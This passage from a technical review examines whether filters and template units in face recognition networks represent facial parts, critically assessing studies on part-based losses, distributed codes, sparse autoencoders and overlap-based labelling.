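where cᵢ is the average location for filter *i* and c is the mean of all 320 averages. It was 6.9 pixels for the base network, 17.1 with the spatial loss and 18.7 with both losses, on faces 96 pixels wide. In the base network, the averages clustered near the centre of the image.

Yin and colleagues take the cluster as a sign that ordinary filters don't attach to particular parts, but two different patterns could produce the same average near the centre. A filter might peak on the nose in every face, or it might peak on an eye in half the faces (17 pixels above and to the left of the centre) and on the opposite corner of the mouth in the other half (17 pixels below and to the right).

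The standard deviation of the peak positions separates these cases, since it would be 0 for the nose filter and 17 for the other. Averaged over all the filters, it was 25.7 pixels in the base network, for both positive and negative peaks. With both losses, it fell to 12.9 for positive peaks and 13.4 for negative ones. Peaks placed at random in the image would have a standard deviation of about 28 pixels along each axis, or 39 with the two axes combined. Whether the reported figures are for each axis or for both combined, peaks in the base network were spread over much of the face, so most of its filters can't have consistently detected something at the centre.

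A deviation of 12.9 pixels is still large for a facial part. If the faces fill the frame as they do in a standard aligned crop, the centre of an eye is only about 23 pixels from the tip of the nose. The trained filters seem to respond to one area of the face more reliably than to a single part.

Keeping fewer cells per map made the peaks slightly steadier. The deviation of the positive peaks was 14.7 pixels with 144 cells, 13.5 with 72 and 12.9 with 24. It was 25.7 in the base network, which kept all 576 cells, but that network also lacked the losses, so the drop from 25.7 to 14.7 doesn't show how much the filtering contributed by itself.

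Some evidence suggests that the filters follow facial parts rather than fixed positions. Yin and colleagues show heat maps for ten filters in which the response stays on the same part as the head turns. When they covered five regions of the face, the template entries that changed most belonged to filters whose average peaks were near the covered region. The largest change was about 0.6 for an eye or the mouth and 0.15 for the forehead. This is stronger evidence than a heat map that a filter depends on a part, but the occlusion loss had trained the network to confine such changes to a few filters.

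The thesis also reports a weaker result from a harder test, in which Yin and colleagues tried to use the filters to find which areas of a face were hidden. They divided each face into 24 squares and classified each square as covered or visible by a vote of its filters, counting weak, scattered or displaced peaks as signs of a covering. On 810 photographs of people in glasses or scarves, the method got an average of 58% of the squares right, which is lower than reliable part detectors should score. In the example they show, the covering hides 8 of the 24 squares, so calling every square visible would have scored 67% on that face.

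### Finding people by one part of the face

If a group of filters represents the nose, the corresponding template entries should be enough to find faces with similar noses. Yin and colleagues tested this on 300 photographs, two each of 150 people. They compared only the entries linked to one part and checked whether the closest match was the other photograph of the same person. This search succeeded 71% of the time for eyes, 69% for the nose and 58% for the mouth. A random guess would succeed about once in 299 attempts.

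The published paper describes choosing the filters by their average peak locations. In the thesis, Yin and colleagues describe choosing the entries that changed most when they covered the part, which would be 60 of the 320 in their standard setting. These rules could pick different filters, and the second links them more strongly to the part because it depends on what happens when the part is covered.

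The high scores show that the selected entries carry a lot of information about identity, but not that this information comes from the named part, because neither account compares the results with those for 60 entries chosen at random. This matters because templates can be highly redundant. Sun and colleagues, for example, could reduce every entry in theirs to a 1 or a 0 with little loss of accuracy. The examples of retrieved faces are more suggestive, as some show different people whose noses or mouths look alike. Pasting one person's nose onto another's face would test the claim more directly, since the nose filters should then match the donor.

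### The effect on accuracy

Yin and colleagues tried to make filters interpretable without losing accuracy, and largely succeeded. The table shows results for CASIA-Net on IJB-A, a collection of faces photographed in uncontrolled conditions. Each figure is the percentage of same-person pairs that the network accepted as matches when it wrongly accepted 1% of different-person pairs.

| Training | Original faces | Artificially covered | Naturally covered |
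|---|---|---|---|
| Identity only | 74.3 | 61.8 | 64.4 |
| Identity only, with covered faces added | 78.9 | – | – |
| Spatial loss | 78.1 | 66.6 | 64.2 |
| Occlusion loss | 76.7 | 75.2 | 66.5 |
| Both losses | 79.3 | 76.2 | 66.8 |

On the original faces, using both losses together raised accuracy by 5.0 points, but adding covered faces to ordinary training raised it by 4.6. Yin and colleagues credit the gain to the design of the losses, but at this threshold most of it could have come from the extra training images. The losses may help more when the network can accept only 0.1% of different-person pairs. Accuracy there was 49.0% with ordinary training, 56.6% with covered faces added and 60.2% with both losses, though the margins of error are about 5 to 7 points.

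The losses made little difference to a much stronger network, a ResNet50 trained on about a million images. At the 1% threshold, it scored 94.8% without them and 94.6% with them. At the stricter threshold, it scored 86.0% without them and 87.9% with them. These results support the modest claim that filters can be confined to regions of the face without clearly reducing performance.

These results give less support to the idea that resistance to occlusion is a by-product of part-based filters. The spatial loss alone produced most of the spread in peak locations, but it improved accuracy on artificially covered faces by only 4.8 points and made no real difference on naturally covered ones. The occlusion loss alone improved accuracy by 13.4 points on the artificial coverings, which were of the kind used in training. Training on covered faces is therefore a simpler explanation for the resistance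 than better-separated filters. The natural-occlusion column is hard to interpret because its margins of error reach about 7 points. It also lists the same figure and margin of error for the occlusion loss alone as for a version with both losses, which may be a copying mistake.

Networks trained without either loss can also resist occlusion. Sun and colleagues covered faces with blocks of 50 by 50 pixels and found that one DeepID2+ network still reached 89.2% accuracy, while an older method of describing facial texture fell to about 70%. They attributed the network's resistance to its depth. A network's ability to recognise partly hidden faces is therefore poor evidence that it has filters for facial parts.

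### Interpretable networks for animals

Earlier work on animals had produced more sharply localised filters, but often at some cost in accuracy. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted each filter in a late layer to respond to one part of one kind of animal, such as the head of a cat. They had no part labels to train with, so they described what the feature map of such a filter should look like. For a map of *n* by *n* cells, they wrote out one target map for each possible location μ of the part:

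T(*i*, *j*) = τ × max(1 − β ‖(*i*, *j*) − μ‖₁ / *n*, −1).

Here τ is a small positive constant, β is 4, and the double bars denote the number of horizontal and vertical steps from the cell to μ. On a 14 by 14 map, the target is positive up to three steps from its peak and reaches its lowest value seven steps away. Another target, used for images of other animals, is negative everywhere.

The loss is the negative of the mutual information between the real maps and the targets. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, so the loss is lowest when each real map clearly fits one target. This trains each filter to have a single peak on its own kind of animal and to stay inactive on the rest. The network also masks each map by multiplying it by the target centred on its strongest response and setting negative values to zero, which removes activity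 far from the peak.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the overlap measure from Network Dissection to score the result. A filter matches a part in an image if their intersection over union exceeds 0.2, a much stricter cut-off than the original 0.04. The filter's score is the proportion of images in which it matches its best part. For networks that recognised one kind of animal at a time, the average score rose from 0.495 to 0.770 in VGG-16 and from 0.348 to 0.654 in AlexNet.

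VGG-16's accuracy at telling one kind of animal from other images fell from 98.66% to 95.39%, but its accuracy at distinguishing six kinds rose from 89.71% to 91.60%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters early in training made later learning easier.

The part score was measured after the mask had removed distant activity, so some of the gain could come from the masking rather than from a change in what the filters respond to. The parts were also large. A cat's "head" included its eyes, ears and nose, so a high score doesn't show that a filter could tell an eye from a nose.

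In a longer study, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested the mask with and without the loss. They measured how much the distance between a filter's peak and a landmark, such as the head, varied between images. As a fraction of the image diagonal, this instability was 0.139 in the original VGG-16, 0.125 after they added an ordinary layer to match the size of the new network, 0.094 with the mask alone, and 0.096 with both the mask and the loss. The mask therefore accounted for essentially all of the improvement in the top layer.

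The loss did reduce instability one layer down, from 0.134 with the mask alone to 0.126 with the mask and loss together. It also concentrated the responses before the mask acted on them, raising the share of activity near the peak from 0.370 to 0.566.

Zhang and colleagues also labeled the filters by hand, assigning 55.8% of those in the cat network to the eyes and 32.7% to the nose and mouth. In the horse network, they assigned 75.0% to the torso. The same loss attached filters to different parts depending on the animal, which suggests that the recognition task still largely determined which parts the filters represented.

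This design doesn't transfer easily to face recognition. It assigns each filter to one category and assumes that categories don't share parts, but each person is a separate category and all faces have the same parts.

### Allowing two peaks

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Activation Template Matching Loss for Explainable Face Recognition*, adapted the target maps for faces. Their Explainable Channel Loss needs neither part labels nor covered faces. Since a person has two eyes, they allowed a map to have up to two peaks. They made each two-peak target by combining two one-peak targets, taking the higher value in each cell. A 14 by 14 map allows 196 one-peak targets and tens of thousands of two-peak ones, so they used a sample of 400. All the targets count equally, so peaks on an eye and the chin satisfy the loss as well as peaks on both eyes.

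They trained three networks on 17 million photographs without aligning the faces, which makes it harder for a filter to match a part merely by responding at a fixed position. However, a face detector had cropped the photographs, so noses would still tend to be near the middle. In the examples they show, one filter responds over the mouth, another over the nose, two over single eyes and one over both eyes.

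The measurements are much less striking than the pictures. Lin and colleagues marked the strongest 10% of each enlarged map, compared that area with seven facial regions, and averaged the best overlap scores across maps. The table gives these averages for LaPa, one of their five test collections, and accuracy at matching pairs of photographs from the standard LFW collection.

| Network | Part score, ordinary | Part score, new loss | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, new loss |
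|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 0.164 | 0.171 | 91.95% | 92.15% |
| VGG16 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 93.20% | 94.08% |
| VGG19 | 0.042 | 0.043 | 90.96% | 91.75% |

Across all five collections, the part score rose in 13 of 15 comparisons and fell in two. The increases were mostly small, and a filter could score well without matching the same part each time, for example by overlapping the nose in one photograph and the hair in the next. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how consistently each filter matched one region. Consistency usually improved too, but it was highest in VGG19, which had by far the lowest overlap. Inactive filters might explain both results, because a filter with no response overlaps every region equally badly, and a program could assign it to the same region every time.

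The loss most clearly reduced the number of peaks, which it directly controls. On one collection, the average number of peaks per map fell from 3.7 to 2.6 in VGG13 and from 3.0 to 1.7 in VGG19. The loss made the maps simpler without hurting accuracy, but there is little numerical evidence that it made the filters match facial parts much better. The accuracies are also low for face recognition, partly because the faces weren't aligned.

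### What this implies about ordinary networks

The experiments show that a network can have filters that respond only to particular regions of the face and still recognise people well. Recognition therefore doesn't rule out such filters, even if ordinary networks lack them. The modified networks could also be used to check other tests, since a test that finds no localised filters in them is probably not sensitive enough.

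Whether ordinary networks lack filters tied to facial parts is a separate question. The main evidence that they do is that the filters' peak responses moved around in Yin and colleagues' base network. The 25.7-pixel figure is an average over 320 filters, so a minority could still have steady peaks. That would fit the findings on object recognition networks, where people could match a few filters to parts but not most. Hierarchical Network Dissection later labeled many filters in face networks trained without such penalties, though by a lenient standard.

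Peak locations can also make a useful detector look unstable. A filter for hooked noses may respond strongly to a hooked nose and hardly at all to other faces. Its map still has a highest value on every face, and where the response is weak, that value could fall anywhere. If the standard deviation counts weak peaks as much as strong ones, the filter will seem unstable even though it responds strongly only to noses. Measuring the deviation only on faces that strongly activate the filter would help distinguish this from real instability.

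The evidence also comes from a narrow range of networks. Yin and colleagues reported peak locations only for CASIA-Net, which was far less accurate than their ResNet50. Zhang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both left out residual networks, because their shortcuts add the output of earlier layers to later ones and so mix patterns from different filters in one map. Many current face recognition systems use residual networks.

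Few researchers seem to have continued this approach in 2025 and 2026. Most of the recent work tries to explain networks after training. *A Responsible Face Recognition Approach for Small and Mid-Scale Systems* (2025) describes methods that trace a decision back through the network, methods that change the image and watch the output, and one that examines what whole layers have learned. Borsukiewicz and colleagues and Todorov and colleagues also worked with existing networks.

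## The view that facial features are spread over many units

A network could represent the shape of a nose without a filter that detects noses. If the shape slightly changed the responses of fifty filters, later layers could recover it by combining them. A researcher who tested the filters one at a time would find only fifty weak, confusing responses. Most of the evidence that networks work this way comes from the entries of the template, so it applies only indirectly to convolutional filters.

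### Deleting most of the template

Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, measured how many units of a face template are needed to recognise people. They used a 101-layer ResNet, trained on about 5.7 million images of 58,020 people, that gave each face a template of 512 units. They ran about 22,000 images of 3,531 people through the network, kept only a random subset of the units, and compared the shortened templates by cosine similarity. They repeated this with 50 random subsets of each size.

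They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random pair of photographs of one person gets a higher similarity score than a random pair showing different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Units kept | Share of the template | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | about 1.0 |
| 16 | 3% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.72 |

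The choice of which units to keep made little difference. The journal version, *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (Parde, Colón and colleagues, 2021), reports the same pattern in a second network with a different design.

An area under the curve of 0.95 still allows many errors in practice, since a pair of different people would outscore a pair of the same person one time in 20. Yin and colleagues tested their networks at much stricter thresholds, which wrongly accepted only 1% or 0.1% of different-person pairs. Even so, 16 random units carry a surprising amount of information about identity.

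Units that carried the same information would have strongly correlated responses. Parde and colleagues found that 95% of the correlations between pairs of units were between −0.17 and 0.17, so the units carry mostly different information. They also calculated how much of the variation in each unit's response came from differences between people. The average was 69.1%, and every unit fell between 65.7% and 76.1%. With about six photographs per person, even random groups of the same sizes would account for roughly 16%. The narrow range is more informative than the average, because no unit stood out as a specialist or as irrelevant to identity.

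By contrast, individual units carried little information about sex or head angle. Sex accounted for only 0.45% of the variation in a typical unit and 4.1% in the best one. If the best unit's responses to women and to men followed bell curves of equal width, it would classify about 58% of faces correctly. A linear classifier using all 512 units was right 91.1% of the time. Head angle accounted for 0.2% of the variation in a typical unit, but all the units together predicted it to within 7.35 degrees. With 32 units, the predictions were no better than chance.

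This seems to contradict the results for DeepID2+, whose best single neurons separated some attributes with about 97% accuracy. The way each network produces its template may explain the difference. Cosine similarity depends only on the angles between templates, so rotating all the templates together changes no score. If one unit carried all the information about sex, a rotation could spread that information thinly over all 512 units, and the network would recognise people just as well. Training therefore does little to favour the version that people find easy to interpret, and Parde and colleagues conclude that a network is extremely unlikely to arrive at it by chance.

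The rotation argument is strong for templates but weaker wherever a network processes each unit separately, for instance by setting negative responses to zero. A rotation before that step would change the result, so the individual units have a special status. DeepID2+'s neurons switched on and off in this way, and convolutional filters usually do too. This could be why Bau and colleagues found that rotating the filters of an object recognition network removed 80% of the matches with concepts. The argument therefore doesn't show that convolutional filters lack individual meanings.

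Parde and colleagues then looked for more informative axes with principal component analysis, which finds new axes for a set of vectors and ranks them by how much the vectors vary along each one. Information about identity lay mainly in the first 150 axes, sex mostly between axes 150 and 200, and head angle beyond 200. Each original unit was about equally related to all three groups of axes, so the units mixed information that the new axes separated fairly well. Identity, sex and head angle are not facial parts, however, and the study leaves open whether the shape of the nose would have its own axis.

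### What deletion shows about use

Deletion is the most direct way to test whether a network uses a unit, but what the result shows depends on where the unit is. In a finished template, deleting units shows how well the remaining ones work alone. Good results with 16 random units show that no particular unit is necessary, but the other 496 still contribute to the cosine similarity when two full templates are compared.

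Overall accuracy is also a poor test of any single unit. If 512 entries are of similar size, each supplies about 0.2% of the sum that determines the score. Deleting a unit that measured the nose perfectly could therefore have no noticeable effect on accuracy. A more sensitive test would be to delete the unit and check whether the network began to confuse people who differ mainly in their noses.

In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) deleted random units from VGG-16, a face recognition network with 13 convolutional layers. They set a share of the units in every convolutional layer to zero, then tested whether a classifier could still use each layer's responses to tell people apart. Deleting 10% of the units had little effect on accuracy. Deleting 30–50% greatly reduced accuracy in the later layers, and deleting 70–90% left the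 network unable to distinguish people.

By contrast, deleting 97% of a template left enough information for an area of 0.95. This is probably because damage inside the network accumulates from layer to layer, and each layer receives patterns unlike those in training. Deleting template entries only shortens a vector the network has already computed. When Wang and colleagues deleted 30% of the units in a single layer, later layers still worked nearly as well, unless the damage was in the first layer. Convolutional layers can also lose many units without much effect, so a small drop after deleting one filter wouldn't show that the filter is meaningless.

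### Units that respond to particular people

Wang and colleagues also searched for units that respond more strongly to certain people. They used 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each, and called a unit identity-selective if its responses differed between people by more than chance would explain. Some of these units responded more strongly to one celebrity, and others to several.

Identity-selective units appeared in every layer, including the first, whose filters cover only a few pixels. Wang and colleagues suggest that simple differences in contrast, wrinkles or makeup are enough to distinguish people in that first layer. A unit can evidently be selective for a person without representing anything as complex as a facial part.

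A classifier that used only the identity-selective units could also distinguish 50 new people and, less accurately, cartoon versions of the original photographs. A classifier that used only the other units failed every time. These results might suggest that recognition depends on a special minority of units, though the deletion results are less clear. Deleting the units selective for a single celebrity did about as much harm as deleting a random 10% of all units, and deleting those selective for several celebrities did less. The single-celebrity units would count as especially important only if they made up less than 10% of all units.

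The units that respond to several people are more relevant to facial parts, since a detector for hooked noses should respond to everyone who has one. Wang and colleagues arranged the faces on a two-dimensional map, placing faces close together if they produced similar responses in a layer. In the first two fully connected layers, 24.9% and 36.5% of the units that respond to several people favoured people who were neighbours on the map. These units seem to respond to something that similar-looking people share, which could be a nose shape, but also sex or skin tone, both of which varied visibly across the map. The other units that respond to several people favoured people with no obvious resemblance, as one would expect if each unit mixes several features.

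### Varying one facial measurement at a time

Photographs of real people make it hard to separate one feature from another. In *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties...*, a comparison of such networks with the macaque brain, Raman and Hosoya (2020) avoided this problem by using cartoon faces that earlier researchers had designed for experiments on monkeys. The drawings are controlled by 19 parameters, such as eye distance, mouth size and nose height, each with 11 possible values.

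Raman and Hosoya trained a network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers to identify people in photographs, then ran it on 5,000 cartoons generated with random parameter values. They kept only units that responded to faces at least twice as strongly as to objects. For each unit and parameter, they averaged the unit's responses to the cartoons that shared each value, about 455 at a time. Because the other 18 parameters varied at random, their effects largely cancelled out. If the average differed significantly between values, they counted the unit as tuned to that parameter.

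A nose detector should be tuned to the parameters of the nose and to few others. In the lower layers, most units were tuned to only a few parameters, mainly large-scale ones such as the proportions of the face, the direction it pointed and the distance between the eyes. Few involved the nose or mouth. In the upper layers, including the last convolutional one, more units were tuned to many parameters at once. This is the best evidence that convolutional layers mix facial features, because the experiment varied the features independently.

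The counts probably exaggerate the mixing, though. Each unit is a single, fixed cell of a feature map. If a filter responded only to noses, turning the cartoon face or moving all its features up would shift the nose away from the cell and change the response, so the cell would seem tuned to those parameters as well. Tracking the peak response across the whole feature map would avoid this. The counts also include weak and strong tuning equally, and cartoons are quite unlike the photographs the network was trained on.

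In another test, Raman and Hosoya divided a face into 11 patches, gave each a random brightness and checked which pairs of patches affected each unit. In every layer, most of the preferences involved the forehead, which was the largest patch. Its size may have influenced the result, as with the cheek labels in Hierarchical Network Dissection.

### How two units can store three features

The superposition hypothesis proposes that networks store more features than they have units. This is a stronger claim than that features are spread over many units, because two features can both be spread over the same two units without increasing the number stored. In *FaceMINT*, Rot, Jutreša and colleagues apply the hypothesis to face recognition, where they expect a template of 512 entries to hold a much larger set of features.

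A small example shows how this could work. Two units store three features, each as a different pattern of responses:

| Face with | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A hooked nose only | 1 | 0 |
| A beard only | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Glasses only | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Plotted on a graph, the three patterns are arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart, and each arrow is the direction of one feature. We can measure a feature in a new face by multiplying each of the face's two responses by the matching number for that feature and adding the results. For the face with only a hooked nose, this gives 1 for the nose, −0.5 for the beard and −0.5 for glasses. Setting the negative values to zero correctly leaves only the nose.

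If the person with the hooked nose puts on glasses, the patterns add up to (0.5, −0.87). The measurements are now 0.5 for the nose, −1 for the beard and 0.5 for glasses, so only the two features that are present have positive values, but at half strength. If the person also grows a beard, the three patterns cancel to (0, 0), and the network can't distinguish this face from one with none of the features. Superposition therefore works well only when most features are absent from most faces.

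Glasses and beards affect unit 1 as well as hooked noses do, though someone who looked at the faces that activate it most would call it a hooked-nose detector. When a person with a hooked nose puts on glasses, the unit's response falls from 1 to 0.5. Beards and glasses both give −0.5 in unit 1, so the network needs unit 2 to tell them apart. Testing or deleting one unit at a time would give a misleading account of this system, which is simple when described by its directions.

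The results of Parde and colleagues are consistent with superposition but could also arise without it. Mixing a few attributes across 512 units would produce the same weak responses in single units, even if the template held no more features than it has entries.

### Recovering the directions

In the example, the directions are known in advance. For a real template, researchers have to discover them, and sparse autoencoders are now the main tool for this. The first half of a sparse autoencoder turns a template *x* into a much longer code *f*, in which most entries are zero. The second half tries to rebuild the template from the code:

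x̂ = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … ,

where each *dᵢ* is a direction in template space that the autoencoder has learned. Some versions also add a constant vector. In its basic form, training minimises

‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ Σ |*fᵢ*|.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt template, and the second penalises large or numerous entries in the code. The number λ sets the balance between them.

The person with a hooked nose and glasses has the template (0.5, −0.87). The code (1, 0, 1), meaning nose and glasses but no beard, rebuilds it exactly. The code (2, 1, 2) does too, because the three directions cancel when added in equal amounts. The penalty is 2λ for the first code and 5λ for the second, so training favours the correct one.

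The penalty also tends to make the correct entries too small. Newer designs reduce this problem. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest entries, a JumpReLU autoencoder sets entries below a learned threshold to zero, and a gated autoencoder decides which entries are active separately from estimating their size.

None of these designs provides names for the features or guarantees that they mean anything to people. Training rewards short, accurate descriptions of templates, but a short description could still use an entry that stands for one particular person or a mixture of traits. Researchers therefore need to test sparse features in much the same way as they test filters.

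### FaceMINT: naming sparse features by eye

In 2025, Rot and colleagues published FaceMINT, a software library for analysing face recognition networks, and used it to study AdaFace, a convolutional network, and SwinFace, which uses a transformer. They trained four types of autoencoder on each network's templates. Each autoencoder converted a template into a code with 65,536 entries, 128 times as many as the template. The best versions rebuilt the templates almost perfectly, with between 200 and 941 active entries per face. At the upper end, the sparse code uses more numbers to describe a face than the template does.

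Rot and colleagues sampled 200 entries from each autoencoder. They chose only entries active on 0.001% to 0.1% of the training photographs, because entries active on more than 10% rarely showed a clear pattern. They also excluded entries that responded to just one person. For each remaining entry, two examiners independently looked at up to 256 of the photographs that activated it most, and they accepted an interpretation only if they agreed on it.

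Rot and colleagues present 16 named features, including infants, caricatures, baseball caps, eyeglasses, Arab headdresses, bald white men, and older men with beards. A few concern the face itself, such as a large forehead, red cheeks, and the folds from the nose to the corners of the mouth, but none of the 16 is a type of nose. They acknowledge that relatively few of the entries had an obvious meaning.

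To check their labels, they showed 89 people the strongest photographs for 11 of the features and asked what the faces had in common. They then judged whether each answer matched the label. Agreement was between 88.8% and 98.9% for seven features: caricatures, infants, older men with beards, bald white men, young Asian men, covered mouths, and the bindi, a dot worn on the forehead. It was 59.6% for overweight faces, 24.7% for squinting, 19.1% for red cheeks and 16.9% for large foreheads.

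The features that people recognised easily were mostly accessories, hair, age groups or kinds of picture. The four with the lowest agreement concerned the shape, colour or expression of the face. Those labels may still be correct, because people may not notice a slightly large forehead unless someone points it out. The same is probably true of a type of nose, so a survey like this one couldn't settle whether a label for it was correct.

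The strongest evidence comes from Rot and colleagues, who edited a feature out of photographs and measured the change in the matching entry. The last column of the table gives the cosine similarity between the templates of the original and edited photographs.

| Feature | Edited images | Activation before | Activation after | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older men, beards | 16 | 1.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
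| Bald white men | 16 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Baseball caps | 16 | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Eyeglasses | 16 | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| Bindi | 62 | 1.73 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Mean of the five | – | 1.12 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

These large effects show that the entries depend on something the editing removed, which a collection of similar photographs cannot show. The result for older men with beards is especially useful because the editing removed the beards but left the men old. Old age without a beard was evidently not enough to activate the entry.

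The samples are small, however, and the bindi entry may depend partly on one person, who appears in 92 of the 256 photographs that activate it most strongly. The experiment also lacks a comparison edit, such as changing a bearded man's hair. If that edit also switched off the beard entry, the entry would be sensitive to edits in general or to a broader combination of traits.

Rot and colleagues argue that the edits affected only the intended feature, because the number of active entries usually fell by about one (from 942 to 940 for the beard feature). But the total doesn't show whether the same entries stayed active or kept the same sizes, and the template similarities suggest that much more changed. AdaFace's templates for the bearded men had a length of about 21.8. If the beard direction has a length near 1, removing 1.67 units of it should leave a similarity above 0.99, but the measured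 similarity was 0.73. Most of the change must therefore have come from other entries. The edited faces still scored well above the recognition thresholds of 0.25 for AdaFace and 0.2 for SwinFace, so the networks still treated them as the same people.

### SCOUT: searching for a named feature

FaceMINT starts with an entry, which people then name. In SCOUT, Todorov and colleagues start with a description, such as "bald person", and search for the matching entry, so they can look for a chosen feature instead of waiting for it to turn up in a random sample. They tested four recognition networks, two of them convolutional, using shorter codes of 8,192 entries, about 32 of which were active per face.

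CLIP, a separate network that scores how well an image fits a text, ranks the training photographs by how well they match the description. SCOUT takes the 1,024 best matches and the 1,024 worst. For each entry in the code, it calculates a selectivity score,

*S* = *r*⁺ − *r*⁻,

where *r*⁺ is the share of the best matches that activate the entry and *r*⁻ is the share of the worst matches that do. An entry that is active on 90% of the bald faces and 5% of the others scores 0.85. A score near 0 means that the entry is no more common in one group than in the other. Unlike a search for the strongest responses, this takes account of both hits and false alarms.

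SCOUT keeps the ten highest-scoring entries and examines the 10,000 photographs that most activate each one, with at most one per person. It accepts an entry only if CLIP labels at least 80% of these photographs as matching the description. The 80% rule is most meaningful for rare features. If CLIP labeled 75% of all the photographs as showing smiling people, an entry unrelated to smiling could come close to passing, although its low selectivity score should rule it out.

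Todorov and colleagues then tested whether they could change a face by changing its template. For a template *x* and a feature with direction *d* (scaled to length 1), the new template is

*x*′ = (*x* + α*d*) / ‖*x* + α*d*‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. A decoder, a program that reconstructs a face from a template, drew the results, and CLIP scored them. To avoid testing a feature with the same words that had selected it, they used one set of descriptions for the search and another for the evaluation. The evaluation combined five positive and five negative descriptions in 100 different ways, to check that the wording didn't determine the result.

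With α at 0.4, the average score for baldness rose by 0.28 to 0.53, depending on the network, on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger changes raised it by as much as 0.92, while the new template still had a similarity of 0.91 to the original. The largest gains were 0.93 for eyeglasses, 0.84 for smiling and 0.53 for East Asian appearance. Todorov and colleagues also compared two decoders on four other features in one of the networks. The scores rose with both, which makes it less likely that one decoder alone produced the effect.

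The separate descriptions are a good precaution, but the same CLIP model scored both sets. If CLIP tends to confuse baldness with old age, this could affect both the search and the evaluation. The scores also measure only the requested feature. A direction that made people bald, older and more masculine would score as well as one that removed only their hair. Human ratings of several traits, including some that shouldn't change, would be a stricter test.

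Todorov and colleagues report that their changes hardly affected recognition. They set a threshold at which each network accepted 1% of different-person pairs, then applied every direction in the code at full strength, with α at 1. The networks wrongly rejected 0.20–0.33% of same-person pairs before the changes and at most 0.73% afterwards.

Random directions might preserve identity just as well as the learned ones, so the test does not yet show that the features are separate from identity. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given template, with a cosine of around 0.04 in magnitude. A step of length 1 in such a direction multiplies a similarity score by about 0.71, so a same-person score of 0.60 would fall to about 0.42, still far above AdaFace's threshold of 0.25 in FaceMINT. Repeating the test with random directions would show whether the learned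 ones affect identity more or less than chance.

The shorter codes also lose more of the template. Templates that the autoencoders rebuilt had an average similarity of 0.77–0.83 to the originals, compared with almost 1 for a similar autoencoder in FaceMINT that used several hundred active entries. Todorov and colleagues accepted this loss because they wanted a manageable list of features rather than an exact copy. But the missing part may contain the fine differences in shape that distinguish one nose from another.

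### From templates to filters

Both projects analysed the finished template. A sparse feature for beards shows that the template contains information about beards, but not whether one filter, ten filters or a whole layer supplied it.

The features they found may also reflect the method more than the networks. Sparse autoencoders are best suited to things that are either present or absent, and usually absent, such as a cap or a bindi. Every face has a nose, and its width varies by degrees. Rot and colleagues also considered only entries active on at most one photograph in a thousand, which would exclude a feature for any common type of nose. The lack of nose features in their list is therefore weak evidence that the networks don't represent noses separately.

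The same tools could test filters more directly. FaceMINT's software can attach an autoencoder at any point in a network. In the last convolutional stage of a typical ResNet, the input would be the 512 filter responses at one cell of the 7 by 7 grid, and each sparse feature would have a direction of 512 numbers, one per filter. If a direction for noses had a length of 1 and its largest number was 0.98, a single filter would account for 0.98², or 96%, of its squared length, and calling that filter the nose filter would be reasonable. If the direction was spread evenly over all the filters, each would account for only 0.2%. A handful of filters could also account for most of the squared length. Neither FaceMINT nor SCOUT reports this measurement for a face recognition network, so the evidence for spread-out features is much stronger for templates than for convolutional filters.

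## Does activity over a facial region show that the filter detects it?

Much of the evidence about single convolutional filters comes from maps of where they are active. Network Dissection and its version for faces label a filter partly by the region that its active area overlaps most, and Yin and colleagues judged filters partly by where their responses peaked. In photographs of rooms, a lamp can be almost anywhere, so a filter whose activity repeatedly overlaps lamps probably responds to lamps or to something that goes with them. In aligned face crops, however, the nose hardly moves, so a filter that simply responds more strongly in the middle of the picture can overlap the nose as well as a nose detector would.

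### Overlap without a detector

Suppose the nose covers a fraction *p* of the image and the filter's active area covers a fraction *q*. If the active pixels fell at random, a fraction *p* of them would land on the nose, so the two areas would share *pq*. Together they would cover *p* + *q* − *pq*, because adding *p* and *q* counts the shared pixels twice. Over many images, the intersection over union would be close to

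IoU = *pq* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*).

Bau and colleagues used a threshold that makes *q* about 0.005. If the nose covers 10% of the crop, the intersection over union expected by chance is 0.0005/0.1045, or about 0.005. Their cut-off of 0.04 is more than eight times as high, so chance overlap seems unlikely to reach it.

The cut-off guards only against activity at random positions. If the active area always sits at the same spot inside the nose region, the shared area is *q* and the combined area is *p*, so the score is *q*/*p*, or 0.05. That passes the cut-off whatever the face shows.

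*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a later version of the method, keeps both the 0.5% setting and the cut-off. The 0.5% is an average over every position in every image, or about one cell in every four images on a 7 by 7 map. In a mixed collection of photographs, a filter's strong responses could all fall on the few images that contain noses, so *q* could be far above 0.5% in those images. But nearly every face crop contains a nose, so *q* should stay near 0.5% in a collection of face crops.

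Enlarging the map also changes the active area, because the method calculates the threshold from the original values but applies it to the interpolated ones. If one cell's response is twice the threshold and its neighbours are zero, the enlarged map exceeds the threshold over about 61% of a cell's area. A researcher using the formula should therefore measure *q* on the enlarged maps. A fixed response could score above or below 0.05 depending on whether its peak is broad or narrow.

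The size of the part also affects the score. The table compares activity at random positions with activity at the best fixed position, for two values of *q*.

| Share of image covered by the part | Random, *q* = 0.5% | Best fixed spot, *q* = 0.5% | Random, *q* = 10% | Best fixed spot, *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.50 |
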